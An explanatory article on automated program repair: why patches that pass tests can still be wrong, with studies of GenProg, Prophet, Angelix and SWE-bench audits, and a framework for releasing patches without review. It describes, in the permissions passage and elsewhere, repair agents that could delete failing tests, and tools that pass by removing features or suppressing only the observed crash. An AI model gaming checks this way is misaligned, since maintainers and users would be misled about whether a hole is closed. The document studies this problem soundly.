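# Machine-written patches that pass the tests but are wrong, and when they can be released without human review

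## What a machine-written patch is and what counts as correct

Automated program repair is software that changes a faulty program's source code to remove the fault, without a person writing the change. Early tools searched for a fix by trial and error. Newer ones have a language model write it, and the faults they repair include security holes. Somebody then has to decide when to release such a patch to users. A common difficulty is that a patch for a security hole passes every check the project has, but the person who could review it won't get to it for days. In an open-source project, each proposed change ordinarily waits for a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, to read it, as Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes. Releasing the patch without waiting closes the hole days earlier if the patch is right, but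 a wrong patch may leave users believing they are safe when they are not, or break something they rely on.

A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as run the attacker's code or leak data. A patch is a change to the source code, often only a few lines long, which the project ships to its users as an update. Whoever reports a vulnerability usually supplies a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers it; some papers call it a proof of vulnerability (PoV). A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Regression tests are a project's existing tests, which developers rerun after a change to see whether it broke anything.

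*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) explains its repair tool with an example that has all of these parts, a bug in a small web server called nullhttpd. A client that sends data to a web server first announces the data's length, and nullhttpd reserved memory based on that length without checking it. An attacker could announce a negative length, send a long message, and overwrite memory beyond the reserved block, which crashed the server or gave the attacker control of it. The PoC, written as a test, sends such a request and checks whether the server is still running. A regression test fetches the page index.html and compares it with the expected copy. The repair needs both tests because a server that ignores every request would pass the PoC test but fail the regression test.

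### The repair loop

Most repair tools generate candidate patches and then validate them by testing. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into locating the fault, generating patches and validating them. GenProg, a search-based tool, goes through these phases on nullhttpd as follows.

To locate the fault, the tool records which lines of the program run during each test. Lines that run only during the failing test get full weight. Lines that run during both the failing test and a passing test get a small weight (Le Goues and colleagues found that values such as 0.01 worked well). The tool never changes lines that don't run during the failing test. In nullhttpd, this puts nearly all the weight on the five lines that handle incoming data.

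GenProg generates candidates by deleting a statement, swapping two statements, or inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program. It writes no new code, on the assumption that a program which lacks a check in one place probably makes that check somewhere else. The tool compiles each candidate into a runnable program and runs the tests on it. It discards candidates that do not compile or that pass no tests. It scores the rest on the tests they pass, then splits high-scoring candidates in two and joins the halves to make the next generation. The search stops when a candidate passes every test or time runs out. GenProg then removes any changes that a successful patch doesn't need to pass the tests. For nullhttpd, the successful candidate contains a length check copied from another function.

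Language-model agents follow these steps in the same order. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for opening files, searching the code, and running commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to compile and run software. Unlike GenProg, it can write code that isn't already in the program. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The agent looks for the fault, writes a patch, replays the PoC and runs the developers' tests. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again until everything passes.

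Much of the recent engineering goes into the first step. Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues built, starts from the code, a PoC and a sanitizer report. A sanitizer stops a program when it misuses memory and lists the functions that were running. One crash shows only one route to the fault, so Kumushi randomly alters the PoC for up to 12 hours to find other inputs that crash the program, a technique called fuzzing. It records which functions run before each crash, adds functions connected to them in the code, and passes the 20 highest-ranked to the model.

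Repair loops can differ in how strictly they check a patch before accepting it. *ContraFix* (2026) accepts a patch only if it builds, stops the original PoC and variants that caused the same crash from triggering the vulnerability, and passes the regression tests. If a patch fails, ContraFix uses it, the error messages and the earlier analysis in the next attempt.

The agent's permissions also matter. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, forbids its agents to edit or delete tests or to read the project's version history. This is presumably because an agent could delete a failing test instead of fixing the vulnerability, and the history may contain the developers' own fix. Anyone who runs such a loop on a live project should have the system enforce at least the rule about tests, since an instruction in the prompt is weaker protection.

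Although search-based tools and agents work differently, both keep a patch if it passes the tests. They have no other rule for when to stop, so a wrong patch that passes ends the loop just as a correct one does.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A *plausible* patch passes every automatic check the loop runs on it. A *correct* patch removes the fault completely, keeps the intended behaviour and adds no new fault. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct, so it works for the available tests but not in general.

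The literature did not always separate plausibility from correctness. Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair as a patch that makes the program pass a set of tests, which requires only plausibility. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches of GenProg and two similar tools, and assessed the two properties separately. In the same year, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues took the term *overfitting* from machine learning, where a model can match the data it learned from and fail on new data. They gave the repair tool one set of tests and held back another. A patch overfitted if it passed all the tests the tool had seen but failed some of the held-back tests.

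Whether a patch is plausible depends on which checks it has to pass. If a check is added, a plausible patch may stop being plausible even though the patch itself hasn't changed. Calling a patch plausible is therefore of little use to a decision-maker unless the checks are listed. The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had autonomous systems find and patch vulnerabilities. A plausible patch there was one that stopped the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and passed the functional tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that this was not enough in the competition, because the organisers examined the submitted patches by hand afterwards.

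A plausible patch can be wrong in four ways:

- The flaw is still open, because the patch only suppresses the observed crash, a possibility that *PatchBench* (2026) raises against validation with a single PoC.
- The flaw is partly closed, so that the known exploit fails and a variation of it still works, which is the gap that *P2Patch* (2026) searches for by attacking each patched program again.
- The behaviour has changed, as in a patch from the AI Cyber Challenge that passed all automatic validation and, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, produced wrong colours at edges in video images.
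- The patch adds a new flaw, as when generated patches for the image library libtiff removed a faulty overflow check altogether and, as Qi and colleagues report, brought back a hole through which a remote attacker could run code.

### What "correct" is measured against

Most of the difficulty in defining a correct patch comes from the word "intended" in the definition. Qi and colleagues found the right behaviour clear for the faults they studied, but concede that in some cases the correctness of a patch is not well defined. Researchers judge correctness against the developer's fix, what the maintainers meant, or a written specification.

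The developer's fix is the most convenient standard of correctness. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) counts a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the fix the developer intended, meaning that it does the same thing even if the text differs, and as overfitting otherwise. A person usually has to judge the equivalence. For the repair tool *T5APR* (2023), one author compared each plausible patch with the developer's and with correct patches from earlier tools that had gone through public review. Where the text differed, the author applied published rules for equivalence and asked a second author in doubtful cases.

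This standard can reject good patches and accept bad ones. A patch may fix the vulnerability in a different but equally good way, and a comparison of texts would not recognize it as correct. The developer's fix may also be a symptom fix, one that stops the observed crash or attack but leaves its cause in place, and a machine-written patch that reproduced it exactly would count as correct. Wang and colleagues therefore decline to treat developers' patches as ground truth, since even people who know the code well often repair the symptom. Qi and colleagues also found entries in some benchmarks where the developer had deliberately changed what the program does, so there was no fault to repair.

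*Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) names behaviour "intended by developers" as the standard, which is closer to what a user of the software cares about. But intent has to be inferred from the bug report, the documentation, or the developer's test, which the maintainers added with their own fix to show how the fixed code should behave. Such tests can demand too much or too little. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked patches whose labels came from tests built on the official fix. Some patches labelled wrong had failed only because a test required a particular helper name or the exact wording of a message, which the bug report never mentioned, so the researchers relabelled them as correct. They relabelled a few others from correct to wrong because those patches had passed every test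 but failed on a concrete input that the official fix handled.

*SecProbe* (2026) treats the official fix as a statement of the security requirement and accepts any other implementation that meets it. This seems the most sensible standard for security patches, though someone still has to extract the requirement from the code.

A complete written specification would settle most disputes about whether a patch is correct. Smith and colleagues describe repair techniques that use contracts, which are formal conditions on how code must behave, to construct patches that satisfy them by design. But few programs have contracts. In March 2014, by the researchers' count, only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in the main repository of Debian, a Linux distribution, depended on Python's most popular contract library. Without a complete specification, a repair tool works from a partial description made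 of tests and known vulnerabilities. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) concludes that a plausible patch can always fail some test outside the tool's set, so a person has to establish whether it is correct. Even a specification may omit something the maintainers care about.

The three standards can disagree about the web server patch. Suppose the developer's fix answers a negative length with an error message, while the machine-written patch drops the connection without one. Neither the PoC nor the test that fetches index.html would reveal the difference. The patch is wrong if judged against the developer's fix or against a protocol document that requires an error reply, but maintainers who only wanted the overflow gone might accept it. A study that counts every such difference from the developer's fix as a failure will report a lower share of correct patches than one that checks only whether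 the flaw is closed and the program still does its job. Comparisons between studies therefore have to account for the standard each one used. For a release decision, the looser standard is better, provided that it requires every route to the flaw to be closed and that nobody depends on the error message.

None of the three standards helps much on the day of release. There is usually no developer's fix to compare the patch with, because the maintainers would ship that fix if they had it. Asking the maintainers what they intended amounts to the review that takes days, and the specification probably does not exist. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) lists the grounds on which researchers label a patch in practice: it matches the developer's fix, it fails a test, or a person has reviewed it. Tests can only show that a patch is wrong, so a patch waiting for release, which has passed every check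 but which nobody has read, has no label. All we can know about its correctness is how often patches that came out of the same loop and passed the same checks proved correct when someone examined them.

### The order of the decision

That share of plausible patches that are correct is the correctness rate, and the decision turns on it. The steps come in this order:

1. Establish that the patch is plausible. Write down which checks it passed, and confirm that the agent could not alter them.
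2. Estimate the correctness rate for such patches. Published studies give a starting point, and past vulnerabilities in one's own code give a better one.
3. Add further automatic checks and estimate their catch rate, the share of wrong plausible patches that they stop. This changes the correctness rate of whatever is left.
4. Estimate the catch rate of a human reviewer in the same way, because reviewers miss things too. Estimate also how much the wait adds to the exposure time, during which attackers can use a vulnerability that nobody has closed yet.
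5. Put a cost on the extra exposure and a cost on releasing a wrong patch. The second depends on which of the four ways the patch is wrong.
6. Work out the break-even rate, the correctness rate above which releasing without review costs less, on average, than waiting. Release if the estimated rate is above it by more than the uncertainty in the estimates, and otherwise wait for the reviewer.

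## Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Each test checks a program's behaviour on one input, so a test suite covers only a few of the possible inputs. Many programs that pass the same tests behave differently on other inputs, and a repair tool that keeps the first patch to pass may choose one that is wrong on those inputs.

### One buffer, three patches

The C function below copies n bytes into a 64-byte block of memory, called a buffer, and returns 0 to report success.

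```c
int store(char *buffer, const char *source, size_t n) {
    memcpy(buffer, source, n);
    return 0;
}
```

The function never compares n with 64, so a larger n overwrites whatever lies beyond the buffer, much as in nullhttpd. Suppose the project has three tests. Two, with n = 10 and n = 64, check that every byte arrives and that the function returns 0. The third, with n = 100, is the PoC. It checks only that the program doesn't write past the end of the buffer, and the unpatched function fails it. Inserting any one of the lines in this table before the copy makes all three tests pass.

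| Added line | n = 10 or n = 64 | n = 100 | n = 101 (no test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (n == 100) return -1;` | copies everything | returns an error | overflows the buffer |
| `if (n > 64) n = 64;` | copies everything | copies 64 bytes, reports success | copies 64 bytes, reports success |
| `if (n > 64) return -1;` | copies everything | returns an error | returns an error |

Returning an error for every n above 64 is the right fix if callers take a return value of 0 to mean that all their data arrived. The patch that rejects only n = 100 still accepts every other length above 64, so an attacker needs to add just one byte to the known exploit. The truncating patch fixes the memory vulnerability, but a caller that passes 100 bytes now gets a success code even though 36 of them are missing. If those 36 bytes were the end of a list of blocked addresses, the program would start letting those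 addresses in.

All three patches pass because the suite has two gaps. No test uses a length between 65 and 99 or above 100, so the n = 100 patch passes. The test at n = 100 checks only for an overflow, not the return value or the buffer's contents, so the truncating patch passes too.

A machine can supply many of the missing inputs, since it can easily generate lengths, and a test at n = 101 would expose the patch that rejects only 100. Missing expectations are harder to supply. Checking the return value at n = 100 would expose the truncating patch, but somebody first has to decide that an error is the right answer, and the code alone doesn't determine that. The standard C function `snprintf` truncates on purpose. If `store` were documented to do the same, the truncating patch would be right and the one that returns an error would be wrong. A PoC usually doesn't help with this decision,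 because it shows what must not happen but not what should happen instead.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) goes further and treats overfitting as a consequence of undecidability, the fact that for some questions about programs no procedure gives the right answer in every case. On this view a better test suite cannot remove the problem, because without a full specification any suite is only a partial check. That seems right for repair in general, but it can still be possible to prove a particular patch correct. Someone who has specified what `store` should do for each n can prove that the error-returning patch is correct for every n. Undecidability also limits only what a tool can guarantee for arbitrary programs, so we still have to count the tool's wrong patches to learn how often they occur.

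### What searching does to the odds

A developer who understands the overflow is unlikely to write a patch that is wrong but still passes the tests. A search-based tool tries tens of thousands of candidates, so it will often find wrong ones that pass. For example, a test suite that rejects 99.5% of wrong candidates still lets through 200 out of 40,000. If the search space, meaning all the candidates the tool can write, also contains one correct patch, then 201 candidates pass. A tool that tries candidates in random order and keeps the first to pass is equally likely to stop at any of the 201, so it finds the correct patch about 0.5% of the time.

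If c correct and w wrong candidate patches pass the tests, the chance that one picked at random is correct is c / (c + w). With 1 correct patch and 200 wrong ones, that is 1 in 201. A further check that keeps the correct patch and rejects 90% of the wrong ones raises the chance to only 1 in 21, and it would have to reject 199 of the 200 to reach 1 in 2. A reviewer reading the passing patches in random order would read 101 of the 201 on average to reach the correct one. If c is zero, the tool returns a wrong patch rather than none.

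The numbers in this example are in the range that Long and Rinard (2016) measured for SPR and Prophet, two of the better tools of the time, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. Both tools build patches from templates, such as adding a condition to an existing if statement. Long and Rinard ran them on 69 real faults in eight large open-source programs, with 16 search spaces of different sizes. For 45 of the faults, no search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, they never found more than one correct patch, and the most they found for any fault was four.

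Long and Rinard then ran the tools for up to 12 hours on each of those 24 faults and recorded every patch that passed, not only the first. Thirteen of the faults were in php, the interpreter for the PHP web language. For these, SPR in its standard configuration found 197 plausible patches, of which 15 were correct, or about 1 in 13. For the 11 faults in other programs, it found 2,558 plausible patches, of which 8 were correct, or 1 in 320. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the number of tests, since php had 8,471 and none of the other projects had more than 773. For three php faults, only correct patches passed the tests. But for some other php faults, wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by ten or a hundred to one.

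A pooled ratio like 1 in 320 overstates the problem for a typical fault, because the wrong patches are unevenly spread. Long and Rinard calculated that a developer who read up to ten of SPR's plausible patches per fault, in random order, would on average find a correct patch for 2.7 of the 11 faults in programs other than php. If every patch had a 1 in 320 chance of being correct, that average would be far less than one, so some faults must have had only a few wrong patches and others a very large number.

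SPR's standard templates produce patches like the one that rejects only n = 100. SPR can insert an early return with a condition that tests whether a variable equals, or differs from, a value it had during the failing test, which is 100 in the buffer example. The standard configuration does not include greater-than comparisons. Long and Rinard tried adding them, along with comparisons between two variables, which would let SPR generate `n > size` in a program that keeps the buffer's size in a variable. With these additions, the number of plausible patches for the programs other than php rose from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct patches that SPR found in 12 hours fell from 8 to 6.

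Enlarging the search space in every way at once also made Prophet perform worse. The space then contained correct patches for 24 faults, up from 19, but a correct patch was the first to pass for only 6 faults, down from 15. For 11 of the other 18 faults, a wrong patch passed first, and for 7 the tool ran out of time.

### Deleting code is often enough

The easiest way to make a failing test pass is often to remove the code it runs. Qi and colleagues found this in 2015 when they re-examined patches from three tools. GenProg was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 faults, and AE, a deterministic tool, to have patched 54 of the same 105. RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving candidate patches as GenProg does, was reported to have fixed all 24 faults its developers tried.

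Of the 414 GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues examined, 304 were not even plausible, because they gave wrong output on inputs from the test suite that should have rejected them. The test scripts were at fault. For libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops and that is 0 if all went well. For php, the patched interpreter also ran the test script, so a bad patch could crash the script and the tool would count that as a pass. Checks like these have the same weakness as the test at n = 100, which checks only for an overflow.

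Five of GenProg's 110 remaining plausible patches were correct, as were four of RSRepair's 44 and three of AE's 27. For every wrong patch, the researchers had a test that it failed. They found the same problem outside this benchmark when they looked at 11 faults from two earlier GenProg papers. The tool had produced correct patches for only two, both in example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

Most of the plausible patches only removed functionality. For GenProg, 104 of 110 amounted to deleting a statement or a block, or to leaving a function or the program early. The same was true of 37 of 44 for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE. Typically the failing test was the only one that used a certain feature, so a tool could delete the feature without making any other test fail. One such patch left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In the compiler fbc, the fault was an overly strict check against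 a buffer overflow. The patches removed the check, which made the overflow possible.

Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that can do nothing but remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return, and it accepts a patch if the suite passes. On the same benchmark it did at least as well as the tools that were trying to repair something:

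| Tool | Faults tried | Faults with a plausible patch | Faults with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

If a tool that cannot write new logic gets the same score, the score was not measuring repair. Kali's patches were still useful because they often pointed to the exact lines at fault. Knowingly switching off a vulnerable feature can also be a sensible emergency measure. The danger is that a repair loop reports the deletion as a fix, and nobody notices the feature is gone until a user needs it.

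*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives a higher overfitting rate for the three tools in this study, 92 to 98%. That range appears to count every fault for which a tool had no correct patch, including those for which it had no plausible patch (103 of 105 for GenProg, 22 of 24 for RSRepair). Someone who already has a patch needs the rate among plausible patches, of which 89 to 95% were wrong.

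Results were somewhat better for Java programs in the same year. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested Java rewrites of GenProg and Kali, along with Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions, on 224 of the faults in a collection called Defects4J. According to Long and Rinard, 8 of the 42 patches (19%) were undoubtedly correct. Only one analyst checked each patch, by hand, so a few of these judgments could be wrong.

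### Tests that the tool never saw

Smith and colleagues used held-out tests, one advantage of which is that they are faster than reading patches by hand. They studied 998 faulty versions of six short homework programs from an introductory C course, for which the instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. The repair tools used tests that the instructor had written from the assignment. The held-out tests came from running KLEE, a program that analyses code and generates inputs to reach every branch, on the instructor's solutions.

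GenProg and RSRepair each made 62,240 attempts and found a plausible patch for a little under 60% of the versions they tried. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. Suites that covered more of the required behaviour led to better patches. Patches also generalised much better when the tool had worked from the instructor's tests than from KLEE's, although the two suites are similar in size. Tests that a person derives from the requirements therefore seem to be more useful to a repair tool than tests that a machine derives from code.

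In the same study, when a program already passed nearly all its tests, the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. This matters for software in use, which is normally in that condition before anyone repairs it. A bad patch can do more damage to a nearly correct program because more of it works to begin with. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. Matching students is a low standard, but their results show that human-written patches can be wrong in the same way.

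GenProg and RSRepair shuffle code around, and one could hope that a tool that reasons about the code would do better. Semantics-based repair treats the value of a suspicious expression as an unknown, works out which values would make the tests pass, and has a solver construct an expression that yields them. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, ran Angelix, the leading tool of this kind at the time, as well as its predecessor SemFix and two versions of Angelix with other solvers. They used the homework programs and a second benchmark, Codeflaws, from programming contests. These are the shares of plausible patches that failed at least one held-out test:

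| Tool | Homework programs | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 75% | 54% |
| Angelix with the CVC4 solver | 80% | 84% |
| Angelix with the Enumerative solver | 81% | 87% |
| SemFix | 90% | 68% |

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* summarizes these results as 73 to 81%, roughly the rates from pooling the four tools on each benchmark. The rates for individual tools vary much more. Since a patch can pass all the held-out tests and still be wrong, the true rates are probably somewhat higher. The programs are all small, so the percentages don't transfer to larger software such as a web server or an image library.

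A solver can produce a wrong patch when it has too few tests. In one case, a student's program for finding the median of three numbers had a wrong condition. The repair tool Angelix first worked from a single test with the inputs 6, 2 and 8, for which the condition had to be false. The solver found an expression that was false for those inputs, but the patched program gave the wrong answer for 8, 2 and 6. Given 8, 2 and 6 as a second test, for which the condition had to be true, Angelix found a repair that works in general.

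In another median program, Angelix's solver produced a wrong patch, while two other solvers found a correct one. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the other solvers trying variables before constants. A patch that relies on particular constants, such as the number 100 in the buffer example, tends to fit only the tests at hand.

More tests did not reliably help these tools. When Le and colleagues varied the share of the suite that a tool could use, the overfitting rate hardly changed, which contradicts what Smith and colleagues found for search-based repair. On the contest programs, they also had Angelix use every available test from the start instead of beginning with two. This raised the number of patches from 81 to 126, but it also raised the share that overfitted from 54% to 81%. The researchers suspect the suites were too weak for this to work. A contest program had only 3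 visible tests on average, compared with about 40 hidden ones.

### What better tests, ranking and richer templates change

Defenders of automated repair can argue that these were early tools with poor tests. Better tests, better ranking of candidate patches and richer templates each help, up to a point.

The php results are good evidence for better tests, but a stricter suite can only remove wrong patches, not add a correct one to the search space. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong GenProg patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two faults, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. SPR's templates could express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 faults, but GenProg's search space contained only 3 of those patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for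 224 Java faults, where automatically generated tests changed which patch the tool produced but did not turn incorrect patches into correct ones.

That result is disappointing for the developers of a repair tool but fairly good for somebody deciding on a release, because returning no patch does less harm than returning a wrong one. A stricter test suite raises the share of passing patches that are correct, even if the number of correct patches stays the same.

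Ranking changes the order in which a repair tool tries candidate patches. Prophet learned from human developers' patches which features correct patches tend to have, and it tries the most promising candidates first. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 faults, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. With SPR, which searches the same space but orders candidates by hand-written rules, the first passing patch was correct for 11. For the programs other than php, a developer willing to read up to ten of Prophet's patches per fault would read 45 in all and get five correct fixes. If the candidates were in random order, the developer would read about 76 and get two.

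These figures slightly overstate Prophet's accuracy, because they cover only the 24 faults for which at least one of the 16 search spaces held a correct patch. Prophet found a plausible patch for 22 of them, and the first one it found was correct for 15 of those 22 (68%). For the other 45 faults in the benchmark, any patch from these search spaces that passed the tests would have been wrong, and nobody knows which group a new fault belongs to when it comes in.

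Richer templates made it possible to repair many more faults, as the comparison between SPR and GenProg shows. But when Long and Rinard tried larger search spaces, both tools got worse at putting a correct patch first. They conclude that a tool needs information from outside the test suite to pick the few correct patches out of the many that pass.

ClearView, an earlier system that repairs running programs, is their example of how much such information can help repair security holes. It watches normal runs and learns conditions that always hold, such as a certain length never exceeding 64. When an attack violates one, ClearView generates patches that enforce it. In a test by a team of attackers, it stopped the attacks on nine of ten vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox. For eight of the nine, it needed at most three attempts at any single flaw. For the ninth, it also had to patch two flaws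 that its earlier patches had exposed.

Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches to be correct. The other five may only stop the attack, which has some value for a security hole but does not repair it.

How much wrong patches matter in practice also depends on how many of them reach a person. Long and Rinard's thousands came from running a tool for 12 hours and keeping every patch that passed the tests, while a tool that stops at its first success produces one patch per fault. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, examined how large the problem is in practice and proposed a baseline for more realistic benchmarking. If the list is short, a developer who reads every patch can discard two or three wrong ones quickly. If nobody reviews the patches, the length of the list doesn't matter, only whether the released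 patch is right.

The tools in these studies date from before language models wrote patches, so their rates are not a reliable way to estimate the correctness of a patch written in 2026. A language model proposes far fewer candidates than GenProg did, and it has learned from a lot of human code, which makes it more like Prophet. But an agent that retries until the suite passes is still searching for a patch that passes. *Automatic Programming* (2024) argues that overfitting remains whatever technique produces the code. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) measures how much overfitting is left when language models repair faults in whole code repositories.

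## How often language models' bug fixes that pass the tests are right

Most of the evidence on language models' ordinary bug fixes comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Several groups have rechecked patches that passed the tests, and the more thorough groups judged between a tenth and a third of them to be wrong. The share depends heavily on how closely the researchers looked.

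### How SWE-bench scores a fix

An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set, the developer's tests, comes from the pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review and merge) that closed the issue. These tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set is the project's regression tests. The patch solves the task if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

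A patch counted as solving a task is therefore a plausible patch, but it has passed a harder check than most patches awaiting release. Developers usually haven't written a test for the issue by the time of the release decision, so agents often write their own.

Tests that a model generates from the issue are a weaker check than a benchmark's hidden tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on 449 tasks that compared the two. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated tests, 50 (22%) failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33%). When the models could revise their patches against the generated tests, 22 more of Claude's patches passed them, but the number that passed and then failed the hidden tests rose by 14, so most of the gain was overfitting. Both models are now old, but agents still retry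 in this way.

### Checking the solved issues again

In an early audit, SWE-Bench+, researchers checked by hand 251 patches that GPT-4 produced using SWE-agent, a tool that lets a model browse and edit a repository. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that 12.75% of the patches passed the tests but were incorrect. The researchers also found issues whose text already contained the solution. Excluding the leaked solutions and the patches that passed only because of weak tests cut the system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *TestJack*.

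Weak tests matter more than leaked solutions when deciding whether to release a patch. A patch copied from a bug report may be good code, and the leak only makes the model look more skilful than it is. The 12.75% is therefore more informative than the steep drop in the score, though it is too low if it leaves out fixes that were merely incomplete.

PatchDiff, a later method, uses differential testing, which runs the patched program and the developer's version on the same inputs and looks for differences. Wu and colleagues report its results for 877 plausible patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. The benchmark runs only some of the developers' tests. The researchers first ran all of them, which alone exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). This check takes the least effort of any in this section because the tests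 already exist.

The differential tests then flagged 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had not caught. A patch can differ from the developer's version without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical of the 260, about 97 of the 877 patches (11%) were definitely wrong, including the 23 that only the developers' tests had caught. If every undecided patch was wrong too, the share rises to 31%. More test runs won't narrow that range much, because many of these patches can't be judged until someone decides what the program should do.

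UTBoost has a language model write additional tests. Its developers also found mistakes in the software that reads the test output and records a pass or a fail. Correcting those mistakes, even without the additional tests, changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in GenProg's test scripts a decade earlier, so the test harness is worth checking before trusting any rate it produces.

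*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran UTBoost's tests and its own on the same 11,041 passing patches, from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of them (1%), while those from *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 (20%) and lowered the highest-ranked system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. To create the *SWE-ABS* tests, a model first writes tests for code that the developer's fix affects but no existing test reaches. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and a test to catch each one.

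New tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the developer's patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%, which is a reasonable lower figure for anyone who doubts the corrections.

One of their examples comes from Django, a web framework. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

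Yu and colleagues also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Of these, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. GenProg's wrong patches, by contrast, mostly deleted something. A deleted feature is fairly easy to spot, but code that lacks a necessary conversion looks ordinary. Incomplete fixes are also particularly worrying for security, because an attacker can look for the case that the patch missed.

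### What maintainers would merge

Another way to check a patch is to ask the project's maintainers to review it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 machine-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

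Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when based on the maintainers' decisions instead of the automatic grader's results.

Half understates how many of the patches were correct, however. The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance verbose or against the project's conventions. Poor style is a nuisance for whoever edits the code next, but it doesn't make the fix wrong. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Still, maintainers rejected some patches that had passed every test because they did not resolve the issue or had bugs.

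Maintainers turned down 32% of human patches that projects had merged. This is a warning about human review in general, because a rejection depends partly on who the reviewer is.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The benchmark also rejects some correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

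In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation` (pylint is a tool that checks Python code). That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that calls the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

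OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer public tasks. In July it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers, working in panels of five per task, counted 249. Some tests are too strict, some task descriptions are misleading or omit requirements, and some tests cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing weak tests.

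In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to measure how many correct patches the strict tests reject. They flagged a task if two language models both predicted that its tests would fail some reasonable fix, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of Pro. They then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the developer's tests. Of these, 61% now passed.

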